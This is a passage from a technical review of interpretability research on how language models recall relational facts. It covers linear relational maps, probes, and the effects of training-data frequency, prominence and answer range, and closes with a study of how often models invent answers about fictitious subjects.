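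Most maps worked best on their own relation, but some were interchangeable. Three relations link occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics to a stereotypical gender. Each of their maps scored around 65% on all three relations, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the characteristics map did. The map for a word's first letter also worked on superlatives, probably because "strong" and "strongest" often begin with the same token. The pattern held in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, including on a larger set of 79 relations. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties, such as a gender or a country, rather than specific relations.

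Shared properties would also explain why the maps compress so well. Storing 47 full matrices for GPT-J takes about 788 million numbers. The researchers replaced them with a single structure that produces a matrix for any of the relations, and versions with fewer than a million numbers gave more correct answers than Jacobian-based maps, which averaged 41%. But on facts left out of its training, the structure scored 42% across the 79 relations, not far above the 30% from always giving the most common answer. It could produce a working map for a new relation only if that relation closely resembled one it had already seen. Arithmetic was an exception, as the structure scored 96% on unseen operations after training on others such as "plus 6".

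If maps extract only properties, they should confuse relations whose answers are of the same kind. A country's capital and its largest city are both cities in that country, so a map that extracts "city" could not tell Canberra from Sydney. Rohweder and colleagues examined this in OLMo with 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city and for which the model knows both. They split each map into the part that depends on the country, $\beta Ws$, and the offset. Then they combined the offset for one relation with the matrix for the other:

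| Target | Tested | Own matrix | Other relation's matrix | Offset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

With the matrix for largest cities and the offset for capitals, the map produced as many capitals as before. The matrix seems to bring out several facts about the country, and the offset then determines which one the map outputs. If so, the matrices could extract broad properties, as Christ and colleagues propose, while the complete maps still distinguish the two relations. The offset would act like the attention heads in Pythia that raise the scores of many countries regardless of the subject.

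The matrices are not fully interchangeable, though. When the matrix was estimated from a question about currencies, the map found only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The test is also small, and even the unmodified maps failed on 10 of the 22 countries in each relation. Some of those errors were famous cities, such as Geneva for Switzerland and Paris for Morocco.

Relations between word forms seem to depend less on the offset. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in GPT-J and Llama-7B, the matrix alone does nearly as well as the full map for these relations.

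### A probe that finds what the Jacobian misses

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) compared the LRE, which is built from eight examples and their slopes, with another way to look for a linear map: a probe trained on thousands of sentences. The probe takes the hidden state of a sentence and predicts the probabilities that the model would give to a short list of answers if asked a question about that sentence. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities differ from the model's. The questions were about a sentence's language, its tense, whether it expresses an opinion, and whether it is true.

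In the middle layers of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe's predictions matched the model's answers on tense and truth with F1 scores of at least 0.9. The LRE came close to the probe only on truth and failed to approximate the model in the other cases. A researcher using only the LRE would have concluded that Llama doesn't encode tense linearly.

The probe's results also differed between models. For the language of a sentence, its F1 was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Gemma. Changing the possible answers about truth from "true" and "false" to "valid" and "invalid" or "yes" and "no" had little effect on the probe in Llama but a large one in Gemma, especially in early layers. The best layer also depended on the question. Language and tense were already easy to read in early layers, while the probe performed best on truth and opinion in the middle layers.

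On opinions, Llama did slightly worse than a program that always gives the most common answer, but the probe matched Llama's answers with an F1 of 0.88. A linear map can therefore reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its knowledge. The results from Valer and colleagues show that the LRE can miss a linear map that exists. They don't show that a better probe would find one for chief executives, because the study tested properties of sentences, each with 2 to 20 possible answers.

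### Why linear maps might exist at all

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* offers a theory of why such simple maps work. In the one-layer model described earlier, where the facts sit in the subjects' vectors, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a small network can select the right fact. They give each possible answer a code made of +1s and −1s. A subject's vector is then a stack of codes, for example one for birthplace, one for occupation and one for native language. The question supplies the number $j$ of the requested relation. For each number $v$ in block $\ell$ of the stack, the feed-forward network computes

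$$[v - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+ - [-v - 2|j-\ell|\,]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. In the requested block, $j = \ell$, and the expression gives back $v$. In every other block, the network subtracts at least 2 from a number that is either 1 or −1, so both terms are zero. Only the requested code survives, and the network needs no list of facts to do this.

For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, each vector needs $6R\log_2 N + 1$ numbers. With 4,096 subjects and 8 relations, that is 577 numbers, and doubling the number of subjects adds 48. Total storage still grows with the number of facts because every subject has its own vector.

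Small models that the researchers trained on random facts learned similar solutions. With 128 numbers per vector, they memorised all the facts for up to 16 relations, whereas models whose subject vectors stayed random needed 512 numbers to do the same for 16. When the researchers deliberately made the vectors too short, with 24 to 48 numbers, 78–84% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.4% by chance.

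For a fixed relation, picking one block out of a stack is a linear operation, so the theory predicts a linear map for every relation whose answers are in the subject's state, including a person's mother and a company's chief executive.

To look for such maps in real models, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on 42 relations of people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. The probes predicted the first token of the answer from the subject's state, for subjects left out of training. Across five models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the probes were right 58–66% of the time for people and 33–46% for films. On facts from T-REx that the models knew, the probes averaged 53–55% in three models, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer. As with the LRE, accuracy varied widely between relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes got 86% for the languages a person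 speaks and 35% for places of birth.

This only partly supports the theory. The researchers did not edit the pretrained models to test whether they use the stacked facts, and the 42 relations did not include parents or chief executives. Films, the category with the lowest scores, had several relations whose answers are people, such as director and screenwriter.

### Does a missing map mean a different mechanism?

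Hernandez and colleagues infer from the linear maps' failures that GPT-J uses a more complicated, non-linear method for relations such as a company's chief executive. That is possible, but there are other explanations.

The relations with the lowest scores have hundreds of distinct answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a model can't reliably encode so many in linear form at a single layer. A simpler possibility is that an approximate map makes small errors everywhere, which are more likely to put a wrong answer first when there are many similar candidates. But the number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because the Pokémon relation has only 44 answers and a faithfulness of 15% in GPT-J, while the relation for superheroes' arch-enemies has 90 answers and reaches 30%. In OLMo, the average number of subjects that share an answer correlates only weakly with faithfulness, at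 0.36 across 28 relations.

Scoring only the first token doesn't explain the low scores on parents well, because many mothers share a first name, which should make it easier for the map to match the model. Scoring this way does change what the test measures, since the state just before the answer mainly has to predict a first name such as "Mary" and may not yet represent the surname.

The choice of layer and $\beta$ probably doesn't explain the low scores for chief executives and fathers. Rohweder and colleagues tuned both for each relation, and the scores in OLMo were still 5% and 7%. Faithfulness for company headquarters was 21% in GPT-J but 54% in OLMo, so a relation that scores low in one model won't necessarily score low in another. Scores also depend on how often the facts appear in training text and how strongly the subject's name suggests the answer.

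The most serious rival explanation for the LRE's failures is the method used to estimate the map. Valer and colleagues found linear structure where the LRE had failed. Ravfogel and colleagues, using hundreds of training examples, found it for a target where the original eight-example method had detected none. Edits based on the failed maps still changed GPT-J's answer to the intended one for 31% of chief executives and 39% of mothers, which would be hard to explain if these relations had no linear structure.

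A low LRE score is therefore weak evidence for a separate mechanism. A better test would train a linear map on all the chief executives that a large model can name, score it on complete names, and compare the result with that for a relation with about as many answers and equally famous subjects.

A high score also doesn't prove that two relations share a mechanism. The map condenses everything between one layer and the end of the model into a single step, so two relations with equally good maps could still depend on different attention heads and neurons.

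## Explaining why some relations are easier than others

Models may recall some relations better than others for four main reasons. A relation's subjects may be famous, the training text may often mention a subject together with its answer, the answer may be something the subject is known for, or there may be few answers to choose from. Capitals of countries have at least the first two advantages, while mothers of celebrities have only the first. These advantages often occur together, so a correlation between one of them and recall doesn't show that it causes better recall. The same factors might also explain why a linear map works for some relations and fails for others.

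### Famous subjects

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on 16 Wikidata relations, to test how a subject's popularity affects recall. They measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and tested ten models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-3. For almost every relation, models did better on more popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.1 in the smallest GPT-Neo model and about 0.4 in GPT-3.

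In results from 2022, larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and GPT-3 scored 19%. When newer models such as Gemini-3-Pro get obscure subjects wrong, it is mostly because they fail to recall facts they have stored.

Popularity mattered much more for some relations than for others. Accuracy on the directors of films rose steadily with the popularity of the film. Accuracy on the country where a place is located was high and did not rise with popularity, probably because models could guess the answer from the place's name. A weak link between popularity and accuracy can therefore be a sign of guessing. On questions about capitals in EntityQuestions, an older set of questions, models did well on the most popular places. They also did well on very obscure ones, because many obscure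 places have names that contain the answer. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille.

Popularity can explain a gap between two relations only if their subjects differ. Will Smith's page has the same number of views whether the question is about his occupation or his mother. To explain a gap between relations that share a subject, researchers have to count how often the training text mentions the answer, preferably together with the subject. Merullo and colleagues found only 48 mentions of Smith's mother, Caroline Bright, in the Pile, GPT-J's training text.

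### Counting facts in the training text

Such counts require access to the training text, which few developers publish. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, solved this by training 12 models of up to 1 billion parameters on the English Wikipedia alone. They labelled the people, places and things mentioned in that text, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. A plain text search misses these indirect mentions and does not separate mentions of the football team from mentions of the city of Buffalo.

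Researchers compared five ways to predict which PopQA questions their largest model would get right: page views of the subject, page views of the answer, the number of passages that mention the subject, the number that mention the answer, and the number that mention both. The last of these, co-occurrence, tracked accuracy best. The model answered 7.4% of all questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together.

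Frequency still left a lot unexplained. Gottesman and colleagues tested the model every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had gained and lost. It learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times since the previous test, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Relations also differed in when learning peaked, which was between steps 60,000 and 80,000 for religions and between 80,000 and 100,000 for countries. How the text states a fact may matter too. Among frequent facts, those the model got right were somewhat more likely to appear with both names written out, instead of a pronoun or description.

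Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, estimated how recall grows with frequency. They trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and counted the sentences that name both the subject and the answer of each fact in BEAR. The models scored 26–33% on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and 79–89% on the rest. The researchers then fitted a curve for the probability of a correct answer after $x$ sentences:

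$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right).$$

$L_0$ is the error rate that would remain however often a fact appeared, $x_0$ is the additional error rate for a fact that never appears, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly errors decline. The fit gave $L_0 = 0$, $x_0 = 0.88$ and, for the model that learned most efficiently, $\alpha = 0.120$. For that model, the probability of a correct answer is 12% with no matching sentence, 34% with 10, 49% with 100 and 62% with 1,000. The model can be right with no matching sentence because it can guess from BEAR's list of answers, and because the sentence count misses some statements of the fact.

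The curve is too low for very frequent facts. It gives 78% even for a fact with 100,000 sentences, while the model got 85% of facts with at least 1,024 sentences right. These figures also pool all of BEAR's relations, so part of the rise may come from easy relations having more of the frequent facts.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, a larger model with public training data, in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. For 1,197 facts from 12 relations, each in 12 languages, they counted the training documents that contain both the subject and the answer. The logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability that the model recalled a fact.

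That figure describes averages over many facts, and single facts are much harder to predict. The researchers looked for the cut-off that best separates recalled facts from the others. In English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which predicted 82% of outcomes correctly. But OLMo recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. The best cut-off also ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic, so there is no general number of mentions after which a model recalls a fact.

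### Frequency and linear maps

Merullo and colleagues examined whether frequency also determines which relations have a good LRE. They used 25 factual relations from the 47-relation set and dropped only the continents of landmarks from the analysis. They reconstructed the batches of text used to train OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, in their original order. They searched about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 names, counting a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its answer appeared in the same training sequence. They fitted an LRE for each relation at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to 2 trillion. Their main measure was the causality score, because faithfulness can be high for a model early in training that keeps giving the same answer.

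The causality score correlated more strongly with average co-occurrence (0.82) than with how often the subjects (0.66) or the answers (0.59) appear. Above a certain average co-occurrence, maps were nearly always good, with causality scores averaging more than 90%. This threshold was about 1,000 co-occurrences for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It applied throughout training, so even early versions of a model had good maps for relations already above it. Some relations below the threshold also had good maps.

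The smallest model had the highest threshold, but three models are too few to establish that size affects the threshold. GPT-J was also trained on a different collection of text, for which the researchers could count only whole documents. Because each threshold is an average over a relation's facts, a few very common pairs can put a relation above it.

Constellations are the clearest exception to the link between good recall and a good map. A star and its constellation co-occur only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named 84% of the constellations correctly when given five solved examples, but the map's causality score was 44%. Products and their makers showed a similar gap, while across all relations recall and causality were within 11 points of each other on average.

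Names may explain both exceptions, because a star's name often contains an abbreviation of its constellation and a product's name often contains the name of its maker. A model could therefore work out the answer even if it has rarely read about the particular star or product. If it does this differently from ordinary recall, a map built for the relation might not capture it. Merullo and colleagues don't test this explanation and leave open how the models recall these two relations.

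They also tried to estimate how often a name appears in the training text from how well the linear maps work. They trained a statistical model to do this on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65% of the answers, compared with 31% for always predicting the average. Estimates for individual facts can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 based on the fact that she is Prince William's mother, and 131 based on the fact that she is Prince Harry's mother.

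All of this evidence is correlational. To show that frequency causes linear maps to form, researchers would have to train a second model on altered text, which Merullo and colleagues considered too expensive.

### What a subject is known for

Rohweder and colleagues propose instead that a linear map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state, before the model has any information about the relation. They measure this with what they call an entity lens, which reads out the model's predictions for what follows "X is known for".

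The lens uses the same slopes as an LRE, but computes them from the neutral prompt. To read a person's state $s$, the researchers take eight other people with states $s_1, \dots, s_8$, compute the Jacobian $J_i$ for each, and calculate either

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i\, s \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i\,(s - s_i).$$

The first version is the plain lens, and the second, the contrastive lens, highlights what distinguishes this person from the other eight. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers then ask the model the real question, such as who the person's mother is, and check how highly the lens ranks the model's answer. The median answer ranked about 7th for the capitals of countries and about 30,000th for chief executives.

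The contrastive result can depend heavily on which eight people are chosen. For a group of French speakers, the median rank of "French" was 47 when none of the eight spoke French and 665 when all of them did. This happens because the subtraction removes whatever the people have in common. The plain lens's results hardly changed.

Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the ranks from the contrastive lens had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. The researchers repeated the test on six other models, and compared the lenses with a simpler method that converts the subject's hidden state directly into vocabulary scores:

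| Model | Contrastive lens | Plain lens | Hidden state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The link between prominence and faithfulness appears in every model, but it is strongest in the one that Rohweder and colleagues studied first. It also depends on the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers put a line break before the original prompt. They added the line break because the hidden states at the very start of the text were unusually large.

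To check that the lens measures prominence, they had OLMo write freely about each subject and recorded how often it mentioned the right answer. It mentioned a city's country 96% of the time, a country's capital 29% of the time, and a person's mother about 10% of the time. Across the 14 relations in this check, how often OLMo mentioned the right answer had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens had it among its top five tokens. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between these mentions and the faithfulness of the linear maps is about 0.70. Prominence isn't essential, though, since the map for a country's largest city has a faithfulness of 92% even though OLMo mentioned that city only 21% of the time.

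A stronger test is to put the lens inside the linear map. Besides swapping matrices between relations, Rohweder and colleagues kept each relation's offset and replaced the part that depends on the subject with the plain lens's reading. They then counted how often the map still gave the right answer:

| Target | Tested | Original map | With the lens | With another subject's lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
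| Capital | 22 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 24 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| Athlete's sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 3 |

For athletes, a reading that contains no information about the question did almost as well as the original map, but for countries it did clearly worse. Using another subject's reading failed almost completely, so the lens must capture something specific to each subject. The result for positions is unstable, however, with the number correct varying from 7 to 20 when the researchers built the offset from 500 different sets of examples.

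### Frequency or prominence

Rohweder and colleagues also counted co-occurrences in OLMo-3's training text, and found a correlation with faithfulness of only 0.46. The frequency of the answer alone did better, at 0.57, and the frequency of the subject hardly mattered, at 0.14. The co-occurrence result looks like a failure to confirm the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found, but the two studies differ in almost every respect:

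| | Study that found 0.82 | Study that found 0.46 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | OLMo-7B, a 2024 version | OLMo-3-7B |
| Relations | 24 | 28 |
| Measure of the linear map | Causality score | Faithfulness |
| Co-occurrence counted within | A training sequence | A whole document |
| Correlation between | Values (Pearson) | Ranks (Spearman) |

The choice of relations may matter most. Three of the 28 relations link first names to a likely birthplace, religion or gender. Few texts that contain both a name and a religion include the claim that people with that name usually belong to that religion, so counting co-occurrences is a poor way to measure how often such facts appear. Merullo and colleagues found a similar drop, to 0.42, with eight commonsense relations.

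Chance may also contribute to the difference between the correlations. With so few relations, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for the higher correlation and 0.1 to 0.7 for the lower one. They overlap, so the studies don't clearly contradict each other.

Frequency and prominence needn't be rivals, either. Paris may be prominent in the hidden state for France because the training text mentions the two together so often. The lens would then measure an effect of frequency. Researchers can test this with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two quantities are related once a third has been taken into account. If $r_{LF}$ is the correlation between lens and faithfulness, and $r_{LC}$ and $r_{FC}$ are their correlations with co-occurrence, it is

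$$\frac{r_{LF} - r_{LC}\,r_{FC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{LC}^2)(1 - r_{FC}^2)}}.$$

Rohweder and colleagues don't report $r_{LC}$, but with $r_{LF} = 0.74$ and $r_{FC} = 0.46$, the formula's numerator stays positive even if the lens and co-occurrence are perfectly correlated. Their co-occurrence count therefore can't account for all of the correlation between the lens and faithfulness. A more accurate count might, since theirs matched only exact names and counted each document once, however many times it mentioned the pair.

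### The number of possible answers

Rohweder and colleagues used partial correlation to control for answer range, measured as the average number of subjects that share an answer. This number was only weakly related to faithfulness and hardly related to the lens, with a correlation of 0.086. Controlling for it raised the lens's correlation with faithfulness slightly, from 0.736 to 0.757. Controlling for how common the answer tokens are also made little difference, and leaving out each type of subject in turn gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

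The range of possible answers matters at the extremes. Faithfulness predictions made with the lens were far too low for some relations with few answers, by 29 points for the gender of a name and 24 for the continent of a landmark. With so few answers, a linear map can often be right even if the answer isn't prominent for a given subject. The predictions were too high for relations where nearly every subject has its own answer, by 38 points for fathers, 30 for mothers and 26 for chief executives. Prominence and answer range therefore seem to have separate effects on how well a linear map works.

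Range may also affect how early a model learns a relation. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tested 40 versions of OLMo-7B saved during training. They compared three relations whose answers are people (authors, directors and chief executives) with seven whose answers are mostly places. Accuracy first reached 80% after about 25,000 training steps on the place relations and about 70,000 on the people relations. By then, the right name was usually among the model's top ten predictions, so the remaining difficulty was ranking it first.

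Hakimi and colleagues think facts about people are probably harder to recall because the training text contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which leaves more candidates to choose from. But they didn't match the facts on how often they appear in the text, which may mention the capital of Canada more often than the chief executive of Pinterest. The test is also small, with 47 facts about people and 113 others.

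In the multilingual study of OLMo, a small answer range seems to have made up for low frequency. Outside English, many of the rare facts that the model got right came from relations such as continent and religion, which have few possible answers. The researchers attribute this to knowledge carried over from English, but their analysis doesn't rule out guessing from a short list, which would produce much the same pattern.

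Researchers can limit this problem by offering the same number of options for every relation and making each answer correct equally often. BEAR does roughly this, and cardinality made little difference in its standard version.

### Matching facts on frequency

To find out how much of a gap is due to frequency, researchers can compare facts from different relations that appear about equally often. They sort each relation's facts into groups by co-occurrence, measure accuracy in each group, and average the groups with the same weights for every relation. If $a_{r,g}$ is the accuracy on relation $r$ in frequency group $g$, the matched score is

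$$\sum_g w_g\, a_{r,g},$$

where the weights $w_g$ add up to 1.

Suppose a model recalls 90% of frequent facts and 20% of rare ones, whatever the relation. If 80% of the test's facts about capitals are frequent, but only 20% of its facts about mothers are, the raw scores are 76% and 34%. With equal weights for frequent and rare facts, both relations score 55%, so frequency explains the whole gap. Any gap that remains after this weighting must have another cause, such as the range of possible answers or guessing.

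The training-text studies described above don't make this comparison. Gottesman and colleagues come closest, because they sort facts by both frequency and relation, but they didn't calculate how much of the accuracy gap would remain after matching.

Matching also has a weakness, because a hundred co-occurrences could include many more statements of the fact for mothers than for capitals. France and Paris appear together in many sentences about football, fashion or flights that don't mention capitals, whereas a celebrity and their mother are more likely to appear together in a sentence about their relationship. Counting statements of the fact would be better, but it requires a program that can recognise the relation in each sentence.

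### Removing facts from the training text

Changing the training text gives stronger evidence than counting. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* describes an experiment with a model of 572 million parameters that had been trained on English. The researchers continued its training on several versions of a Persian collection of text. They then tested it in Persian on 500 facts from 20 relations, with four plausible wrong options for each:

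| Persian training text | Share removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 46.6% |
| Without random unrelated sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |

Before any Persian training, the model scored 26.0%. Removing random sentences did not lower the score, but removing the few that contain both the subject and the answer lowered it by almost 7 points. Sentence-level co-occurrence, or something correlated with it, therefore causes some recall. Removing the other sentences about the subject lowered the score by another 7.6 points. The researchers suggest that the model had also learned from documents that mention the subject in one sentence and the answer in another. Counts limited to single sentences, like those by Christoph and colleagues, would not include these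 cases.

The experiment also shows that frequency and guessing can have opposite effects on accuracy. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world have a median of 284 mentions in the English training text, compared with 196,000 for globally famous subjects. When the model had never seen the subjects in Persian, it could answer 25.0% of the Persian-related questions that it got right in English, compared with 41.5% of the others. When the wrong options were chosen at random, the Persian-related questions became easier than the others, at 55.2% compared with 48.7%, because a Persian name makes an Iranian city easy to pick out.

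These results show that frequency affects the recall of individual facts, but not how much of the gap in recall between two relations is due to frequency. To measure that, researchers would have to remove training text about an easy relation until its facts are as rare as those of a hard one, then retrain the model.

### Training on invented facts

Invented facts let researchers control frequency completely. Jang and colleagues trained a small model equally on five invented relations, and it learned all of them almost perfectly in the familiar wording. Because the scores were all so high, they can't show whether some relations take longer to learn. Testing the model after fewer repetitions would show this, and researchers could also vary the number of possible answers while keeping frequency the same. The experiment also provides little evidence about prominence, because an invented country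 isn't known for anything else that could compete with its capital.

The model's failures on unfamiliar wordings depended mainly on how the prompt ended. When the researchers ended the list-style prompt with "is" instead of a colon, accuracy on capitals rose from 0.2% to 81.4%. Across 16 prompt wordings, recall rose with the number of final words that matched the training sentence, from 2% with one word to 97% with four. Training for four times as long did not improve accuracy on the list-style prompt.

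The ability to handle a new wording also carries over between relations. A model that had practised other forms on currencies later gave 94.4% of new capitals correctly, averaged over two unfamiliar prompts, although it had read those capitals only in plain statements. Even practice with wrong capitals raised this average from 1.2% to 68.1%. A large model has read questions, lists and tables about thousands of relations, so unfamiliar wording is less likely to explain its lasting gaps in recall than those of a small model trained on one kind of sentence.

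## Testing what models answer when they lack the fact

Accuracy scores don't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know", so two relations with the same score can differ greatly for users. Suppose a model correctly answers 20% of questions about who someone's mother is and 20% of questions about which constellation a star is in. If it declines to answer the other questions about mothers but names a constellation for every star, it gives no false answers about mothers, while 80% of its answers about constellations are false. To measure this difference, researchers ask questions that a model can't answer from memory and count how often it declines and how often it makes up an answer, which they call hallucination.

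### Questions about invented subjects

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues built SyntHal, a test with 200 invented subjects for each of 15 factual relations from the 47-relation set. The questions are about, for example, the chief executive of Dalete Systems, the constellation of the star Bolo-03459 and the country of Tedoso Hall. The researchers left out native languages because they would have had to assign languages to made-up people.

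The researchers used ChatGPT to generate parts of names, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and combined the rest with a program. A search of Wikipedia and Wikidata found no match for 2,995 of the 3,000 questions, and the other five were about superheroes. One question asks for the father of Emily Brown, a name many real people have. Refusing is still the right response, because nothing in the question shows which Emily Brown is meant.

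The researchers tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and told them to answer with a single short phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then classified the responses. It labeled any specific answer as invented, even a hedged guess, and everything else as a refusal, including off-topic text. Its labels matched the researchers' own on all 200 responses they checked. A simple program that looks for phrases such as "I do not have information" gave the same label as Gemini for 96.4% of 24,000 responses.

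### Linearity and invented answers

The models invented answers for some relations far more often than for others, and Lu and colleagues compared these rates with how linear each relation is. Instead of deriving an LRE from slopes, they fitted a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ by regression to three quarters of each relation's real facts, and tested the map on the rest. The map takes the subject's state $s$ from the middle of the model and predicts $o$, the state at the answer's own words in a late layer. Their score uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

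$$\Delta\cos = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\cos(Ws_i + b,\ o_i) - \cos(s_i,\ o_i)\big].$$

The score measures how much closer the map's output is to the direction of the answer's state than the subject's state was. Examples include 0.62 for chief executives, 0.69 for fathers, 0.92 for constellations and 0.94 for the countries of landmarks.

All four models invented more answers for relations with a higher $\Delta\cos$, with correlations from 0.58 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.84 in Mistral-7B. With only fifteen relations, these estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for Gemma-7B runs from 0.19 to 0.95. But the correlation stayed above 0.5 in every model whichever relation the researchers left out, so no single relation produces the result. The correlation was 0.90 in a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in one with 123 billion, so the pattern isn't confined to small models.

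Lu and colleagues propose that, for a linear relation, a model has a general method that turns the state of any subject into an answer of the right kind, so it can name a constellation even for a star it has never read about. Under this proposal, the model has no such method for a relation such as chief executive and is more likely to refuse. If this is right, the map fitted to real stars should also predict which constellation the model invents for Bolo-03459. The researchers didn't test this prediction or edit hidden states to see whether weakening the linear structure makes refusals more common. Their evidence is a correlation, which they call suggestive.

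### Other explanations

**Few possible answers.** A relation with a short list of answers may be easy both to fit with a linear map and to guess. The researchers measured answer range in several ways, including the effective number of answers,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_a p_a \ln p_a\Big),$$

where $p_a$ is the share of facts with the answer $a$. Five equally common answers give 5. For the continents of landmarks, where Antarctica is right 74% of the time, the figure can't be above about 2.5.

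The effective number of answers explained 61% of the variation in a regression that also controlled for each model's overall rate of invention. Adding $\Delta\cos$ raised this to 65%, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.088$). $\Delta\cos$ made a clear difference when range was measured more crudely, such as by the share of the most common answer. The regression treats the 60 combinations of model and relation as independent, but they repeat the same 15 relations across four models, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Linearity and answer range are too closely correlated to separate their effects with only 15 relations.

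A model may be more likely to answer questions about names that sound real, such as "Emily Brown", than about names like "Bolo-03459". To check this, the researchers had Gemini rate all 3,000 subjects on five scales, such as how much each name resembled that of a real thing. The correlation between linearity and invention stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 when they controlled for any one of these ratings. The length of the names and questions also made little difference. This is fairly good evidence that realistic names don't explain the correlation, although Gemini's ratings may not match how familiar the tested models are with the names.

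Developers may have trained assistants to refuse questions about private people's parents, which would make them invent answers less often for two of the least linear relations. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the correlation was 0.81 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which wasn't trained as an assistant. However, some of the base version's "refusals" may be off-topic text.

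**Prompt wording.** The instruction to answer with a short phrase may itself discourage refusals. The researchers therefore repeated the test without it, and again with an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer:

| Model | Invented, short-phrase instruction | Correlation with $\Delta\cos$ | Invented, no instruction | Correlation with $\Delta\cos$ | Invented, "I don't know" instruction |
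|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 37.8% | 0.73 | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.1% | −0.12 | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 26.7% | 0.80 | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 27.2% | 0.66 | 0.0% |

Without the instruction to answer in a short phrase, the pattern remained in the three models that still invented many answers. Llama invented too few for its correlation to be meaningful. But adding one sentence that allowed the model to refuse almost eliminated invented answers for every relation, so the relation matters mainly when the prompt pushes the model to answer.

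Every SyntHal question is unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The results therefore don't show that the third prompt is the best one. Testers should also use the same prompt to ask about real subjects, and report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals for each relation.

### Why constellations look so linear

The constellation relation has a $\Delta\cos$ of 0.92, but the map that Hernandez and colleagues built for it in GPT-J had a faithfulness of only 41%. For the relation between products and their makers, the figures are 0.92 and 31%.

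The main reason is probably that a map's output can point in roughly the right direction without identifying the right answer. Suppose that the state for Scorpius is (1, 10), the state for Orion is (−1, 10), and the stars' own states are all (10, 0). A map that returns (0, 10) for every star has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both constellations. The stars' states have an average similarity of 0 with them, so $\Delta\cos$ is 0.995, although the map doesn't distinguish Scorpius from Orion. Faithfulness is stricter because the right constellation has to rank above all the others.

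The two studies also built their maps differently. Lu and colleagues used about 270 stars instead of eight. Their map predicted the model's state after it had read the answer, the constellation's name, rather than just before. The constellation abbreviations in many real stars' names may also help a fitted map. Invented names such as Bolo-03459 don't contain these abbreviations, so a map that relies on them wouldn't explain why models answer questions about invented stars.

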